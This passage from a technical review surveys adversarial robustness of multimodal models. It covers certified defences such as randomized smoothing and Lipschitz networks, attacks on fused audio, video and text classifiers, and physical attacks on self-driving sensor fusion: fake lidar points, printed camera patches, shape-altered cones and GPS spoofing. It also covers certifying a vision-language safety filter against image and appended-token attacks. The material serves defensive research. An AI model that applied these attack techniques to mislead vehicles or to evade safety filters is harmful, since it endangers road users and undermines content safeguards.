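Xia and colleagues describe ordinary smoothing's ℓ2 limit as shrinking like 1/√d, which seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues, but the two results hold different quantities fixed. The limit shrinks at that rate if the total length of the noise is constant, but not if σ is constant for each value.

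The proof works for any two parts of an input, so it also covers late fusion of an image and a sound clip. If each gives the right answer a share of 0.99 with σ = 0.5, the answer is safe as long as ε₁ + ε₂, the combined length of the two changes, is below 2.33. An attacker who changes only one input must therefore make a change twice as large as would be needed against the image alone, and one who splits the change evenly must still change each input by 1.16. If the sound is no better than a coin toss, ε₁ + ε₂ must stay below 1.16, so averaging it in only weakens the guarantee against a joint attack.

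*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) reviews two other methods, which use more information than the vote shares. One projects the data onto fewer dimensions, since real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The other, double sampling, also measures the vote under a second kind of noise. It can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows with √d, which would cancel the √d lost in converting to ℓ∞, but it needs extra computation.

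A third approach builds the guarantee into the network. A network has a Lipschitz constant of K if changing the input by a length r changes the output by at most Kr. Suppose K = 1, and a positive output means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Then an output of 0.6 can't change sign unless the input moves by at least 0.6. Computing this guarantee takes one pass through the network, with no noise or sampling.

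A small enough K is hard to find. Multiplying all the layers' constants gives a valid value, but it is often far too large to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building networks largely from operations that preserve lengths, such as rotations, so that K is at most 1.

*SAGG* (2026) applies Lipschitz constants to a model with a separate encoder for each modality and a linear classifier on top. If the right answer leads by m and only one modality is under attack, the certified radius is m/(2L), where L is that modality's constant. If the attacker changes every modality by the same length, the radius is proportional to 1/√(L₁² + L₂² + …). An added modality therefore shrinks the joint radius unless it increases m. A modality that the model ignores has a constant of zero, so adding it leaves the radius unchanged.

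### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) improved a version of smoothing that cleans each noisy copy before classifying it. A diffusion model, a kind of image generator trained to remove noise, does the cleaning. It leaves errors that can confuse the classifier, so they trained the classifier on noise chosen to make those errors especially harmful. The table compares their results with LipNeXt's, using pixel values between 0 and 1.

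| Method and pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14, 55.8% at 0.42 |
| Denoised smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 62.8% at 0.5, 46.6% at 1.0 |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet, trained for small changes | 57.0% | 41.2% at 0.14 |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet, trained for larger changes | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1.0 |
| Denoised smoothing, ImageNet, less noise | 79% | 74% at 0.5, 64% at 1.0 |
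| Denoised smoothing, ImageNet, more noise | 68% | 29% at 3.0 |

On ImageNet, smoothing is well ahead at a radius of 1.0, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the 64% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Each of their certificates also has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on a sample of 10,000 noisy copies of the picture, whereas LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error.

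Neither method's certificates reach the conventional ℓ∞ budgets. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.7, and changing every value of a 224-by-224 image by 4/255 produces one with a norm of 6.1. Networks that keep more than half their accuracy under attack at those budgets may be that robust, but these certificates can't confirm it.

### Certificates for cameras and lidar

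Huang and colleagues certified systems that detect a car ahead using a camera, a lidar or both. Their attacker turns the car or changes its distance, which alters both sensors' data at once. Their method, COMMIT, divides the range of angles or distances into small steps and adds noise to the data at each step. It takes the median of the system's outputs, then uses the rule for combining the two sensors' changes to cover the angles or distances between steps.

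They tested four systems on 62 simulated scenes for each kind of change. In the table, "Detected" means the system is guaranteed to report the car with a confidence of at least 0.8. "Located" means the box it draws is guaranteed to overlap sufficiently with the true one.

| System | Detected, turned up to 30° | Located, turned up to 30° | Detected, 10–15 m away | Located, 10–15 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
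| MonoCon (camera) | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND (lidar) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs (both) | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CLOCs combines SECOND with a camera-based detector, so comparing CLOCs with SECOND comes closest to isolating the effect of an added camera. CLOCs has better guarantees in all four columns. But fusion doesn't always help, since FocalsConv has no guarantee of detecting the car across the full range of distances, while the camera-only system has one in 27.4% of scenes.

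Some of the zeros reflect weak proofs. When the car could turn by up to 25°, COMMIT couldn't guarantee for any scene that SECOND would locate it. But when Huang and colleagues tested angles a hundredth of a degree apart, SECOND with smoothing located the car at every angle tested in 96.8% of scenes, so the true figure is probably much closer to 96.8% than to zero. SECOND's zeros for detection are different, because the same test also found failures in every scene. SECOND often located the car correctly but with a confidence below 0.8.

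### Certificates for images with text

Certificates for an image and a text can't simply be combined, because each assumes that the other input is clean. Suppose a filter's answer changes once the effects of the two alterations add up to 1. The filter can withstand an effect of 0.9 from either input alone, but not 0.9 from each at the same time.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate for attacks on image and text. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces tokens (words or pieces of words) in the part of the text that an attacker might have appended. One calculation then gives the worst possible vote for any pair of image and text attack budgets.

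The method was tested on LLaVA-Guard, a model that flags unsafe content, using 400 memes whose image and text each looked safe alone but were unsafe together. For the 100 memes that at least one method could certify, the average certified image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token. Smoothing the image alone gave 3.99, so protecting both inputs reduced the radius by about 6%. Certification became much harder as the attacker added more tokens, and with five or more the method certified almost nothing. An MMCert-style baseline certified none of the memes, because discarding parts of the image and text destroyed the combination that made them unsafe.

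The large image radii depend on an unusually low threshold. The filter flags a meme if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks unsafe. With σ = 1, a meme that looks unsafe in half its copies has an image radius of 3.9, whereas under a majority vote its radius would be zero. The low threshold makes unsafe memes hard to hide, but the filter could also flag many harmless ones.

Chatbots pose another problem, because they can word the same answer in countless ways and a vote needs a limited set of options. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to sort replies into groups, such as harmful and harmless. The same method works for a robot that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The guarantee covers only changes to the image, with the text held fixed.

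Seferis and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds even with an imperfect judge, provided the judge errs less than half the time and is equally likely to err in either direction. Without the second condition, the certificate might guarantee only that the judge rates a reply harmless, not that the reply is harmless. For example, if a judge passed 40% of harmful replies as harmless and never made the opposite mistake, a model that gave harmless replies 30% of the time would appear to do so 58% of the time.

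*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies the features that an image encoder passes to a language model. The guarantee uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. If noise with σ = 0.5 leaves an average similarity of 0.9 to the clean features, the paper's theorem guarantees a similarity of at least 0.75 under any attack of length 0.25. At length 0.5, the guarantee falls to 0.48.

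For tasks that compare features directly, such as matching a picture to a caption, this can also guarantee the answer. A chatbot takes many further steps to produce a reply, and a small change in the features might still alter that reply. Jain and colleagues note that certifying the whole process, including fusion, text generation and instruction-following, remains difficult.

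## Are models that combine images, sound and text harder to fool?

The certificates for multimodal models cover only small or sparse changes, so most evidence about how easy these models are to fool comes from attacking them. Some fused models withstand an attack that defeats a single-input model, while others fail even though most of their inputs are clean. Much of the difference comes from whether the inputs are redundant, which of them the attacker can reach, how the model fuses them, and how its developers trained it.

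### Three inputs, one of them attacked

Yang and colleagues found some of the clearest failures by attacking only one of each model's three inputs. One model identified the action in first-person kitchen videos from the video frames, the motion between frames and the sound. An answer counted as correct only if it had both the right verb, out of 126, and the right noun, out of 331. Another model classified film reviewers' comments as positive or negative from video, voice and words.

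Yang and colleagues attacked text by replacing one word per sentence. Their other attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the kind of gradient step used on the panda image and trims the change after each step to keep it within the budget.

On clean videos, the kitchen model with ordinary fusion was right 30.2% of the time. Attacking any one input brought that down to 0.0%. Single-input models did about as badly under the same attack, so the two clean inputs gave almost no protection. But we can't tell whether fusion made things worse when every model scores close to zero, so a comparison with a model that never had the attacked input is more informative. The table gives accuracy in percent, including for a more robust fusion method that Yang and colleagues designed.

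| Task and attacked input | Model without that input | Ordinary fusion, clean → attacked | Robust fusion, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, frames | 21.9 | 30.2 → 0.0 | 31.4 → 16.8 |
| Kitchen actions, motion | 23.8 | 30.2 → 0.0 | 31.4 → 22.1 |
| Kitchen actions, sound | 25.6 | 30.2 → 0.0 | 31.4 → 22.1 |
| Sentiment, text | 69.8 | 79.8 → 39.5 | 82.0 → 66.1 |
| Sentiment, video | 73.4 | 79.8 → 51.2 | 82.0 → 69.9 |
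| Sentiment, voice | 78.6 | 79.8 → 56.9 | 82.0 → 73.2 |

In every row, the extra input helps when it is clean and hurts when someone attacks it, so whether it helps overall depends on how often it is attacked. With ordinary fusion, adding text to the sentiment model helps overall only if attackers alter fewer than about 25% of the texts. With robust fusion, the threshold rises to about 77%. Both figures assume that the attacker alters only the text.

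Averaging the scores of three single-input models did no better than ordinary fusion. One extreme score can dominate an average. For example, if the two models with clean inputs each score the right action 3 points above a wrong one, and the model with the attacked input scores that wrong action 10 points above the right one, the wrong action's total is 4 points higher.

An attacker doesn't need to know how the model fuses its inputs. Yang and colleagues also designed attacks against a single-input classifier that shared one of the fused model's encoders. When used on the kitchen model with ordinary fusion, these attacks cut its accuracy to 0.4% or less, whichever input they altered.

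### Finding the altered input

Yang and colleagues' robust fusion works somewhat like a learned vote. It leaves the trained encoders as they are and adds two parts. The first, called an odd-one-out network, compares the features from the three encoders and outputs four probabilities: one for each modality being the altered one, and one for all three being clean. The second part consists of four small fusion networks. Three of them each leave out one modality, and the fourth uses everything. The model then combines their outputs as

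z = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄,

where e₁ comes from the network that leaves out the first modality and o₁ is the probability that someone has altered that modality. If the odd-one-out network is 90% sure that the sound is false, the fusion network that ignores sound gets 90% of the weight.

During training, Yang and colleagues attacked each modality in turn so that the added parts learned to detect the attack and still give the right answer. The attacks in the table are adaptive, since they were designed with full knowledge of the defence. But each took only ten steps, so a stronger attack might do more damage.

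The defence depends on the inputs carrying overlapping information. In a third task, detecting road users from a camera image and two depth maps, all three inputs show the same shapes. There, the odd-one-out network identified the attacked input at least 93% of the time. In the sentiment task, it did so 86% to 95% of the time. In the kitchen videos, where sound and motion often carry different information, the rate was 73% for attacks on the frames and 85% to 89% for attacks on the other two inputs. When Yang and colleagues replaced the odd-one-out network's output with random guesses, the kitchen model's accuracy under attack fell back to 0.0%.

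Like a majority vote, this approach needs at least three inputs to work out which one to discard.

### When the attacker can reach only one of two inputs

Many multimodal classifiers have two inputs, often sound and video. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) ran one of the larger comparisons of such models. They trained models on about two million ten-second YouTube clips from AudioSet, which has labels for 527 types of sound. They scored the models by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model ranks the right labels above the wrong ones. Each attack's perturbation was limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0.1.

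| Model | Clean | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.383 | 0.183 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Sound and video | 0.427 | 0.310 | 0.339 | 0.182 |

The fused model is much harder to fool than the sound-only model when an attacker can alter only the sound. When the attacker can alter both inputs, the fused model does about as well as the sound-only model does under a sound attack. But altering only the video lowers the fused model's score to 0.339, below the sound-only model's 0.383, which a video attack can't affect. Whether fusion makes a model harder to fool therefore depends on which inputs the attacker can alter.

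Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, found a worse result for fusion. Their fused model identified which of 11 instruments a person in a video was playing. With clean inputs it was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a vision-only model and 59.6% for a sound-only one. A PGD attack on the sound cut the fused model's accuracy to 13.5%, far below that of the vision-only model, even though the picture was still clean.

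As the perturbations grew, the fused model also did worse when both its inputs were attacked than the vision-only model did when its one input was attacked. This is direct evidence that adding a modality can make a trained model easier to fool. Part of the effect may come from allowing more perturbation in total, because the attacker could change the sound as well as the picture. The test set also had only 104 videos.

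### Why one modality often carries the decision

Several groups, including Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, have attacked models trained on Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of short videos of noisy activities such as tap dancing and chopping wood. The studies used somewhat different versions of the collection, different encoders and different attack budgets, so the table is useful only for comparing attacks within each row.

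| Study | Accuracy on clean clips | Sound attacked | Video attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Xu | 72.4% | 6.2% | 1.9% |
| Li and colleagues | 86.5% | 85.6% | 6.6% |
| Yang, Wei and colleagues | 64.3% | 11.0% | 61.6% |

Attacking the sound did almost no harm to Tian and Xu's model but was disastrous for Yang, Wei and colleagues' model, although the two studies used much the same videos. In both studies, the most damaging attack was on the modality that best predicted the answer. Tian and Xu's vision-only model was far more accurate than their sound-only one, and Li and colleagues also found that sound alone was a poor predictor on this collection of videos. Sound mattered more in Yang, Wei and colleagues' model, where removing it cut accuracy to 23.0%, while removing the video cut it only to 48.0%.

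Training tends to make a model depend on one modality, which researchers call modality preference. Once the easier modality predicts most of the training labels, the remaining error is small, so the other modality's encoder gets little further correction and stays underdeveloped. If someone attacks the preferred modality at test time, the model has no good alternative.

Yang, Wei and colleagues worked out the consequence for a model that joins the features of two encoders and feeds them to a linear classifier. They proved that fooling it takes a total ℓ2 change of at least

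(c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²).

Here ζ is the right answer's lead over the nearest wrong one within a modality, c is the weight the classifier gives that lead, and τ is the most the lead can change per unit change in the input. The constant β doesn't depend on the input. If the attacker can alter only the first modality, the denominator is c₁τ₁.

Suppose the numerator equals 1, c₁τ₁ is 4 for sound and c₂τ₂ is 0.5 for video. The guarantee then covers changes of up to 2 to the video alone, 0.25 to the sound alone, and about 0.248 to both together. An attacker who can already alter the sound therefore gains almost nothing by altering the video too. Modality preference weakens this guarantee by raising the weight on the preferred input and leaving the other input with a small lead.

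### How the fusion method shifts the balance

Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about fusion in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*. They trained models to classify a patient's chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, using two X-ray images and the accompanying written report, and compared three kinds of fusion. Early fusion joined the image and text features before classification. Late fusion trained separate image and text classifiers, then trained a small final layer to weight their outputs. The third kind, an ensemble, added the two classifiers' scores.

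The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only when a model has few misses and few false alarms. The image attack was PGD with a budget of 8/255, and the text attack replaced words with synonyms.

| Fusion | Clean | Images attacked | Text attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 94.9 | 90.5 | 49.6 | 12.5 |
| Late | 93.7 | 92.3 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Ensemble | 91.9 | 14.7 | 57.2 | 0.7 |

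The image-only model scored 0.0 under the same image attack, so late fusion appears very effective. Mozhegova and colleagues credit the combination of modalities, but a simpler explanation is that the late-fusion model hardly used the images. The text included the radiologist's findings and overall impression, which often come close to stating the answer, so the final layer could learn to rely on the text classifier. When the text was attacked, late fusion scored 33.0, slightly below the text-only model's 37.3, and attacking the images as well lowered its score by less than two points.

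By contrast, the ensemble, which weighted the two classifiers equally, held up best when the attacker altered the text and worst when the attacker altered the images. Early fusion did well against the image attack and also beat the text-only model under the text attack, so some of the benefit of fusion was real. However, a much larger image budget of 0.2 cut early fusion's score to 18.7, while late fusion still scored 83.5.

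The text attack also chose some synonyms that made no sense in context. One altered report read "The lungs are authorize," which a doctor would notice at once, though an automated system might not.

A model's accuracy on clean data doesn't show which input it relies on. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, demonstrated this with satellite photographs of aircraft, taken in ordinary colour and near-infrared light. To measure a model's reliance on each of these two inputs, they randomly swapped that input between photographs and recorded how far accuracy fell.

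All their aircraft classifiers were between 91.8% and 92.5% accurate, but the early-fusion models relied more on colour and the late-fusion models more on near-infrared. One possible reason is that colour supplies three of the four channels in early fusion, whereas in late fusion each kind of light supplies half the features. That can't be the whole explanation, because on a second task, labelling every pixel of a satellite image, late fusion relied even less on near-infrared than early fusion did. They trained only one model of each design for that task, so the result may partly reflect chance.

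### Extra bands in satellite images

The same group, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, claims more broadly in *Gumby* (Byler, Bishoff and colleagues, 2024) that additional inputs "expand the threat space for adversarial attacks". An earlier paper from the group, *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* (Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023), compared pixel-labelling models trained on colour, near-infrared or both.

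The attacker poisoned the training data instead of altering test images. In one version, the attacker added a small black square to 10% of the training images and relabelled the foliage in them as buildings. The trained model then mistook foliage for buildings whenever a black square appeared.

The attacks succeeded about 89% to 94% of the time on every model. Bishoff and colleagues conclude that the extra band improves accuracy but reduces adversarial robustness, but the evidence for this is weak. They tested three attacks on two kinds of fusion, and the success rate was higher with both bands than with colour alone in four of the six comparisons and lower in the other two. The largest difference was 1.3 percentage points.

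The extra band made a much bigger difference in bad weather. In simulated haze, the overlap between predicted and true regions (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.47 for the colour model, 0.61 with early fusion and 0.53 with late fusion. Near-infrared light passes through haze more easily than visible light, so the simulation put less haze in that band. The poisoning attack worked just as well on a model that used near-infrared alone, so the fused models had no clean band to rely on. Good performance when a sensor is obscured is therefore weak evidence of good performance under attack.

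### Breaking the link between image and text

Some tasks need both inputs because the answer depends on how they relate. A question about a photograph makes sense only with the photograph, and a hateful meme may combine a picture and a sentence that are each harmless on their own. Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues designed an attack for such tasks in *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning* (2021). It looks for the parts of the image or text that most affect the model's fused features, then removes as few of them as it can to change the answer.

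On Pythia, a model that answers questions about pictures, the attack succeeded every time and removed 1.16% of the input on average. Against two models that detect hateful memes, it succeeded 97% of the time on one, removing about 17% of the input, and 83% of the time on the other, removing about 6%. A standard image attack succeeded on 80% of the picture questions and 47% to 59% of the memes, while changing more than 90% of the input values.

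Vishwamitra and colleagues argue that tests using ordinary attacks overestimate the robustness of multimodal models. But the two kinds of attack face different limits, since the standard one makes faint changes to nearly every pixel, while theirs deletes a few parts completely. Deleting the object that a question asks about can also change the correct answer, so a model that changes its answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake. They also didn't run the attack on single-input models, so the results don't show that fusion causes the weakness.

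After adversarial training on 247 attacked examples, one of the meme models classified nearly all of them correctly but remained vulnerable to new ones. Because there were so few examples, this is weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

### Training the whole model against attacks

Larger experiments show that training can help considerably. Yang, Wei and colleagues developed Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT) to correct modality preference. It first trains the encoders with an added penalty that increases the right answer's lead in the weaker modality. Then it freezes the encoders and adjusts each modality's weight to raise a lower bound like the one above. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean inputs and under a joint PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

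| Data | Ordinary training | CRMT | Adversarial training | CRMT with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-Sounds | 64.3 → 26.8 | 75.8 → 46.8 | 65.6 → 50.7 | 76.2 → 60.2 |
| UCF101 (frames and motion) | 74.2 → 43.1 | 78.9 → 43.3 | 72.8 → 59.8 | 75.9 → 60.2 |
| VGGSound (sound and video) | 49.6 → 5.6 | 52.6 → 12.4 | 50.9 → 40.9 | 53.8 → 41.4 |

CRMT raised clean accuracy on all three collections, so robustness did not require giving up accuracy. On Kinetics-Sounds, adding CRMT to adversarial training also raised accuracy under attack by almost ten points. On the other two collections it added half a point or less, so most of the protection there came from adversarial training. Despite the word "certifiable" in its name, the robustness figures come from testing against attacks and are not guarantees.

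The same tests included an earlier defence by Tian and Xu, which pushes sound and video features apart and rebuilds suspect features from a store of clean ones. It raised accuracy under attack from 26.8% to 37.6% on Kinetics-Sounds but lowered it from 43.1% to 24.3% on UCF101, so a defence that helps with one pair of modalities may reduce accuracy under attack with another.

Li and colleagues tried a method that takes less computation, training the model on blends of two clips and their labels. On AudioSet, it raised the fused model's score under joint attack from 0.182 to 0.234, while their version of adversarial training raised it to 0.199. The sound-only model scored 0.183 under attack, but it hadn't had the same training.

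*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2025) introduced VARMAT, a training method that more directly addresses the problem of some modalities being more vulnerable than others. When an attack is small, each modality raises the model's error roughly in proportion to the length of its gradient times the size of its features. VARMAT adds the gradient lengths of all the modalities to the training penalty, so the modality with the largest gradient contributes most. Penalising only the most vulnerable modality worked less well.

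Zhang and colleagues combined VARMAT with four fast kinds of adversarial training. They attacked the encoders' output features, which let them apply the same relative budget to video, sound and text. On a sentiment task with all three inputs, an undefended model's score fell from 77.9% to 0.0% under their stronger PGD attack. With one kind of adversarial training, the model scored 55.8% under the same attack, and adding VARMAT raised this to 68.5%. The largest gain in their tests was 22.2 percentage points, on a humour-recognition task. On a task that pairs images with sound, the best gain ranged from 2.3 to 11.2 points, depending on the kind of adversarial training.

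Robustness to altered features doesn't guarantee robustness to altered inputs. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the penalty that included the size of the features. With one kind of adversarial training, that version kept 72.8% accuracy when they attacked the features but only 2.8% when they attacked the inputs. With the same kind of training, VARMAT kept 65.6% under the feature attack and 53.7% under the input attack. But the VARMAT model that had reached 68.5% under the feature attack kept only 9.6% under the input attack. The input attack could push inputs beyond their natural range, so it may overstate the danger. Input attacks still matter, because an attacker with a microphone or a camera can change the features only by changing the inputs.

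## Do a vehicle's sensors protect one another?

Attackers usually can't edit a car's sensor data directly, so they have to change what the sensors pick up, for example by leaving an object on the road or aiming a laser at the lidar. A change that misleads one sensor may have no effect on another. In several experiments, combining sensors defeated attacks that worked against a single sensor. Researchers then designed attacks against systems that combine sensors, and many succeeded, some by altering only one sensor's data.

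### How each sensor works and how attackers mislead it

A camera records colour, brightness and the direction light comes from, but a single camera can't measure distance. Printed patches and stickers can mislead the software that interprets its pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated two less obvious attacks. One puts an extra lens in front of the camera, which makes part of the scene look larger or smaller. The other uses sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser, which blurs the picture.

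Lidar times how long its laser pulses take to return and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker can detect these pulses and send back others after a chosen delay, so the lidar records points where there is nothing. An attacker can also use lasers to remove real obstacles from the lidar's data, as *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes.

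Radar measures an object's distance with radio waves and its speed from the change in the echo's frequency. It works well in fog and rain but gives a coarser picture than a camera or lidar. False radio signals can make its measurements wrong.

A GPS receiver calculates its position from signals sent by several satellites. Civilian GPS cannot verify who sent a signal, so a receiver may lock onto a stronger fake one. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, note that this attack has worked on phones, drones, yachts and Tesla cars.

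Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. When a vehicle has no satellite signal, it can add up these measurements to estimate how far it has moved, although small errors accumulate. These sensors don't depend on a signal from outside, so an attacker has to disturb the sensor itself. The sound attack on camera stabilisers works this way, because stabilisers use inertial sensors to detect shaking. Drones depend especially on inertial data because they need it to stay level. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that one common drone controller runs 400 times a second.

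### What a physical attacker can reach

A pixel budget limits the size of a change but doesn't account for whether anyone could make it. To add fake lidar points, for instance, an attacker needs a clear line of sight to a lidar that may be moving. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, considered five places to put the laser. The three in line with the victim and another car were feasible with existing equipment. The two off to one side needed more precise aim than anyone had demonstrated.

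Zhang, Luo and colleagues list further obstacles. The laser can create only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, and newer lidars have countermeasures. Creating a fake object within 5 metres of a modern lidar remains difficult. A car also tracks objects over many frames and may disregard one that appears only briefly.

In other ways, a physical attacker has more freedom than a pixel budget allows. A printed patch can completely replace the part of the image it covers, and the attacker can leave it in place for hours.

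### Fake lidar points behind a real car

Hallyburton and colleagues first added fake lidar points without matching them to anything in the camera image. This attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three widely used fusion models. A fourth model, EPNet, was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

They then placed the points in line with a real car, but nearer or farther away. Because the camera can't measure distance, its picture of the real car is consistent with the fake points. A fusion model may therefore match the two and report a car at the wrong distance.

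This attack worked on all eight detection systems tested, three using lidar alone and five using both sensors. Simulations on recorded scenes covered seven of the systems and more than 75 million attacks. When the real car was 15 to 40 metres away, some combination of number of points and distance nearly always produced a false detection. At 35 metres, the attack could also make about half the real cars disappear from the results of every system except EPNet.

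A car counted as vulnerable in these figures if any tested combination worked, so the attacker had many tries. But the attack didn't need many points, as the smallest number that worked usually averaged below 20. It didn't need much precision either, since points scattered at random did about as well as points arranged in the shape of a car.

Fusion made the attack harder, because the fake points had to line up with a real car. It still failed, because the camera had no information about distance, the one thing the attacker changed. Radar measures distance directly and might have exposed the mismatch, but these systems combined only cameras and lidar.

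Hallyburton and colleagues also tested the attack with real equipment. With a laser behind a parked car, they could place a stable cluster of points at different distances and move it gradually. They did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the laser and the target car moving.

An attacker can also fool a model that combines camera and lidar without lining up fake points with a real car. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes an attack on AVOD, one of the three fusion models that had resisted simple fake points. The attack used a search algorithm to position the points and succeeded more than 95% of the time at the best distance.

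### A printed patch can override good lidar data

Cheap attacks on the camera alone can also fool models that combine cameras with lidar. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) designed patches to hide cars and pedestrians from six such models. They left the lidar data unchanged, although lidar is usually the more useful sensor for detecting objects. For comparison, they also attacked BEVFormer, which uses only cameras.

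The table gives the model's mean average precision at finding the objects in the scene when the patch is on the road. When the patch is on a chosen object, the table gives the model's confidence that the object is there. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy, clean → patch on the road | Confidence, clean → patch on the object |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU (both sensors) | 0.82 → 0.35 | 0.71 → 0.17 |
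| BEVFusion-MIT (both sensors) | 0.89 → 0.55 | 0.71 → 0.22 |
| Average of four other fusion models | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.74 → 0.14 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.52 → 0.51 | 0.96 → 0.10 |

Fusion helped slightly when the patch was on the object. Confidence fell by 79% on average for the six fusion models and by 90% for BEVFormer, the camera-only model. But a patch on the road badly affected two of the fusion models while hardly affecting BEVFormer. Under that attack, BEVFusion-PKU was less accurate than BEVFormer, even though the fusion model also had clean lidar data.

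BEVFormer differs from the fusion models in more than its lack of lidar, so other design differences could explain part of this result. The comparison with lidar alone is clearer, because a printed patch barely affects lidar and a lidar-only detector would have been nearly immune. The fusion models were exposed because they mix camera and lidar features before detecting objects, which lets a false camera signal corrupt the result.

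The attacker needed full knowledge of the model and computed each road patch for a single scene in which the victim's car was stationary. In a partly physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed three pedestrians beside a real patch and combined the photographs with lidar data from similar recorded scenes. The model's average confidence that the pedestrians were there fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

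Cameras can also be the weak point in systems that include radar. Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models by altering one sensor's data at a time. Moderate blurring or distortion of the camera image severely worsened the models' performance, while false radar data had much less effect, especially on object detection. The researchers attribute the difference to how heavily the models rely on detailed camera features and to the filtering they apply to sparse radar data. This made the radar hard to exploit, but for much the same reason it couldn't compensate for a bad image.

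### One object that hides from both sensors

If an attack misleads only the camera, a vehicle could in principle rely on its lidar instead. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for an attack that would mislead both sensors. Stickers barely affect lidar, and nobody had shown that lasers aimed at lidar could also fool camera-based detectors. An object's shape, however, affects both the camera image and the lidar points.

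Researchers started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and adjusted its surface until neither the camera detector nor the lidar detector recognised it. The changes averaged about 3.4 centimetres, and the result looked like a slightly damaged cone. They tested four combinations of camera and lidar detectors from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, on 100 recorded scenes each. An attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the object.

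The cones and benches succeeded every time, and toy cars succeeded in at least 91% of scenes. Random changes of a similar size to a cone succeeded only 8% of the time, so the result depended on the careful design of the shape. This is where fusion raised the cost. The attacker needed full knowledge of both detectors and had to find one shape that worked on both. (Toy cars designed for one combination still fooled the others about 75% of the time.)

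In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The physical evidence is more limited. An altered 75-centimetre cube was detected in only 1 of 108 frames of a real vehicle's lidar data, compared with 84 of 99 frames for a normal box, but that test didn't include a camera. Cao and colleagues' only physical test of both sensors used a miniature road, where a small printed cone went undetected at 18 of 20 positions.

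The object defeats fusion because its shape hides it from both sensors, so a third sensor would help only if the shape didn't hide the object from it too. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a car may have a separate emergency brake that uses radar or ultrasound, but they argue that such brakes often fail to prevent crashes and that a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision.

An attacker could instead fake the same object in each sensor, using a separate method for each. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted a false object into camera images and matching points into lidar data. This fooled a fusion model in 85.5% of 400 scenes. They edited the recorded data directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could make the two false signals agree on a road.

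### False satellite positions

Self-driving cars also combine sensors to work out where they are. The usual method is a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of the car's position and of how uncertain that estimate is. Inertial data update the estimate as the car moves, and satellite and lidar readings correct it. (The lidar gives a position by matching its points to a detailed map.)

In one dimension, suppose the estimated position is x with variance P, and a sensor reports position z with variance R. The filter's new estimate is

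x + K(z − x), where K = P/(P + R).

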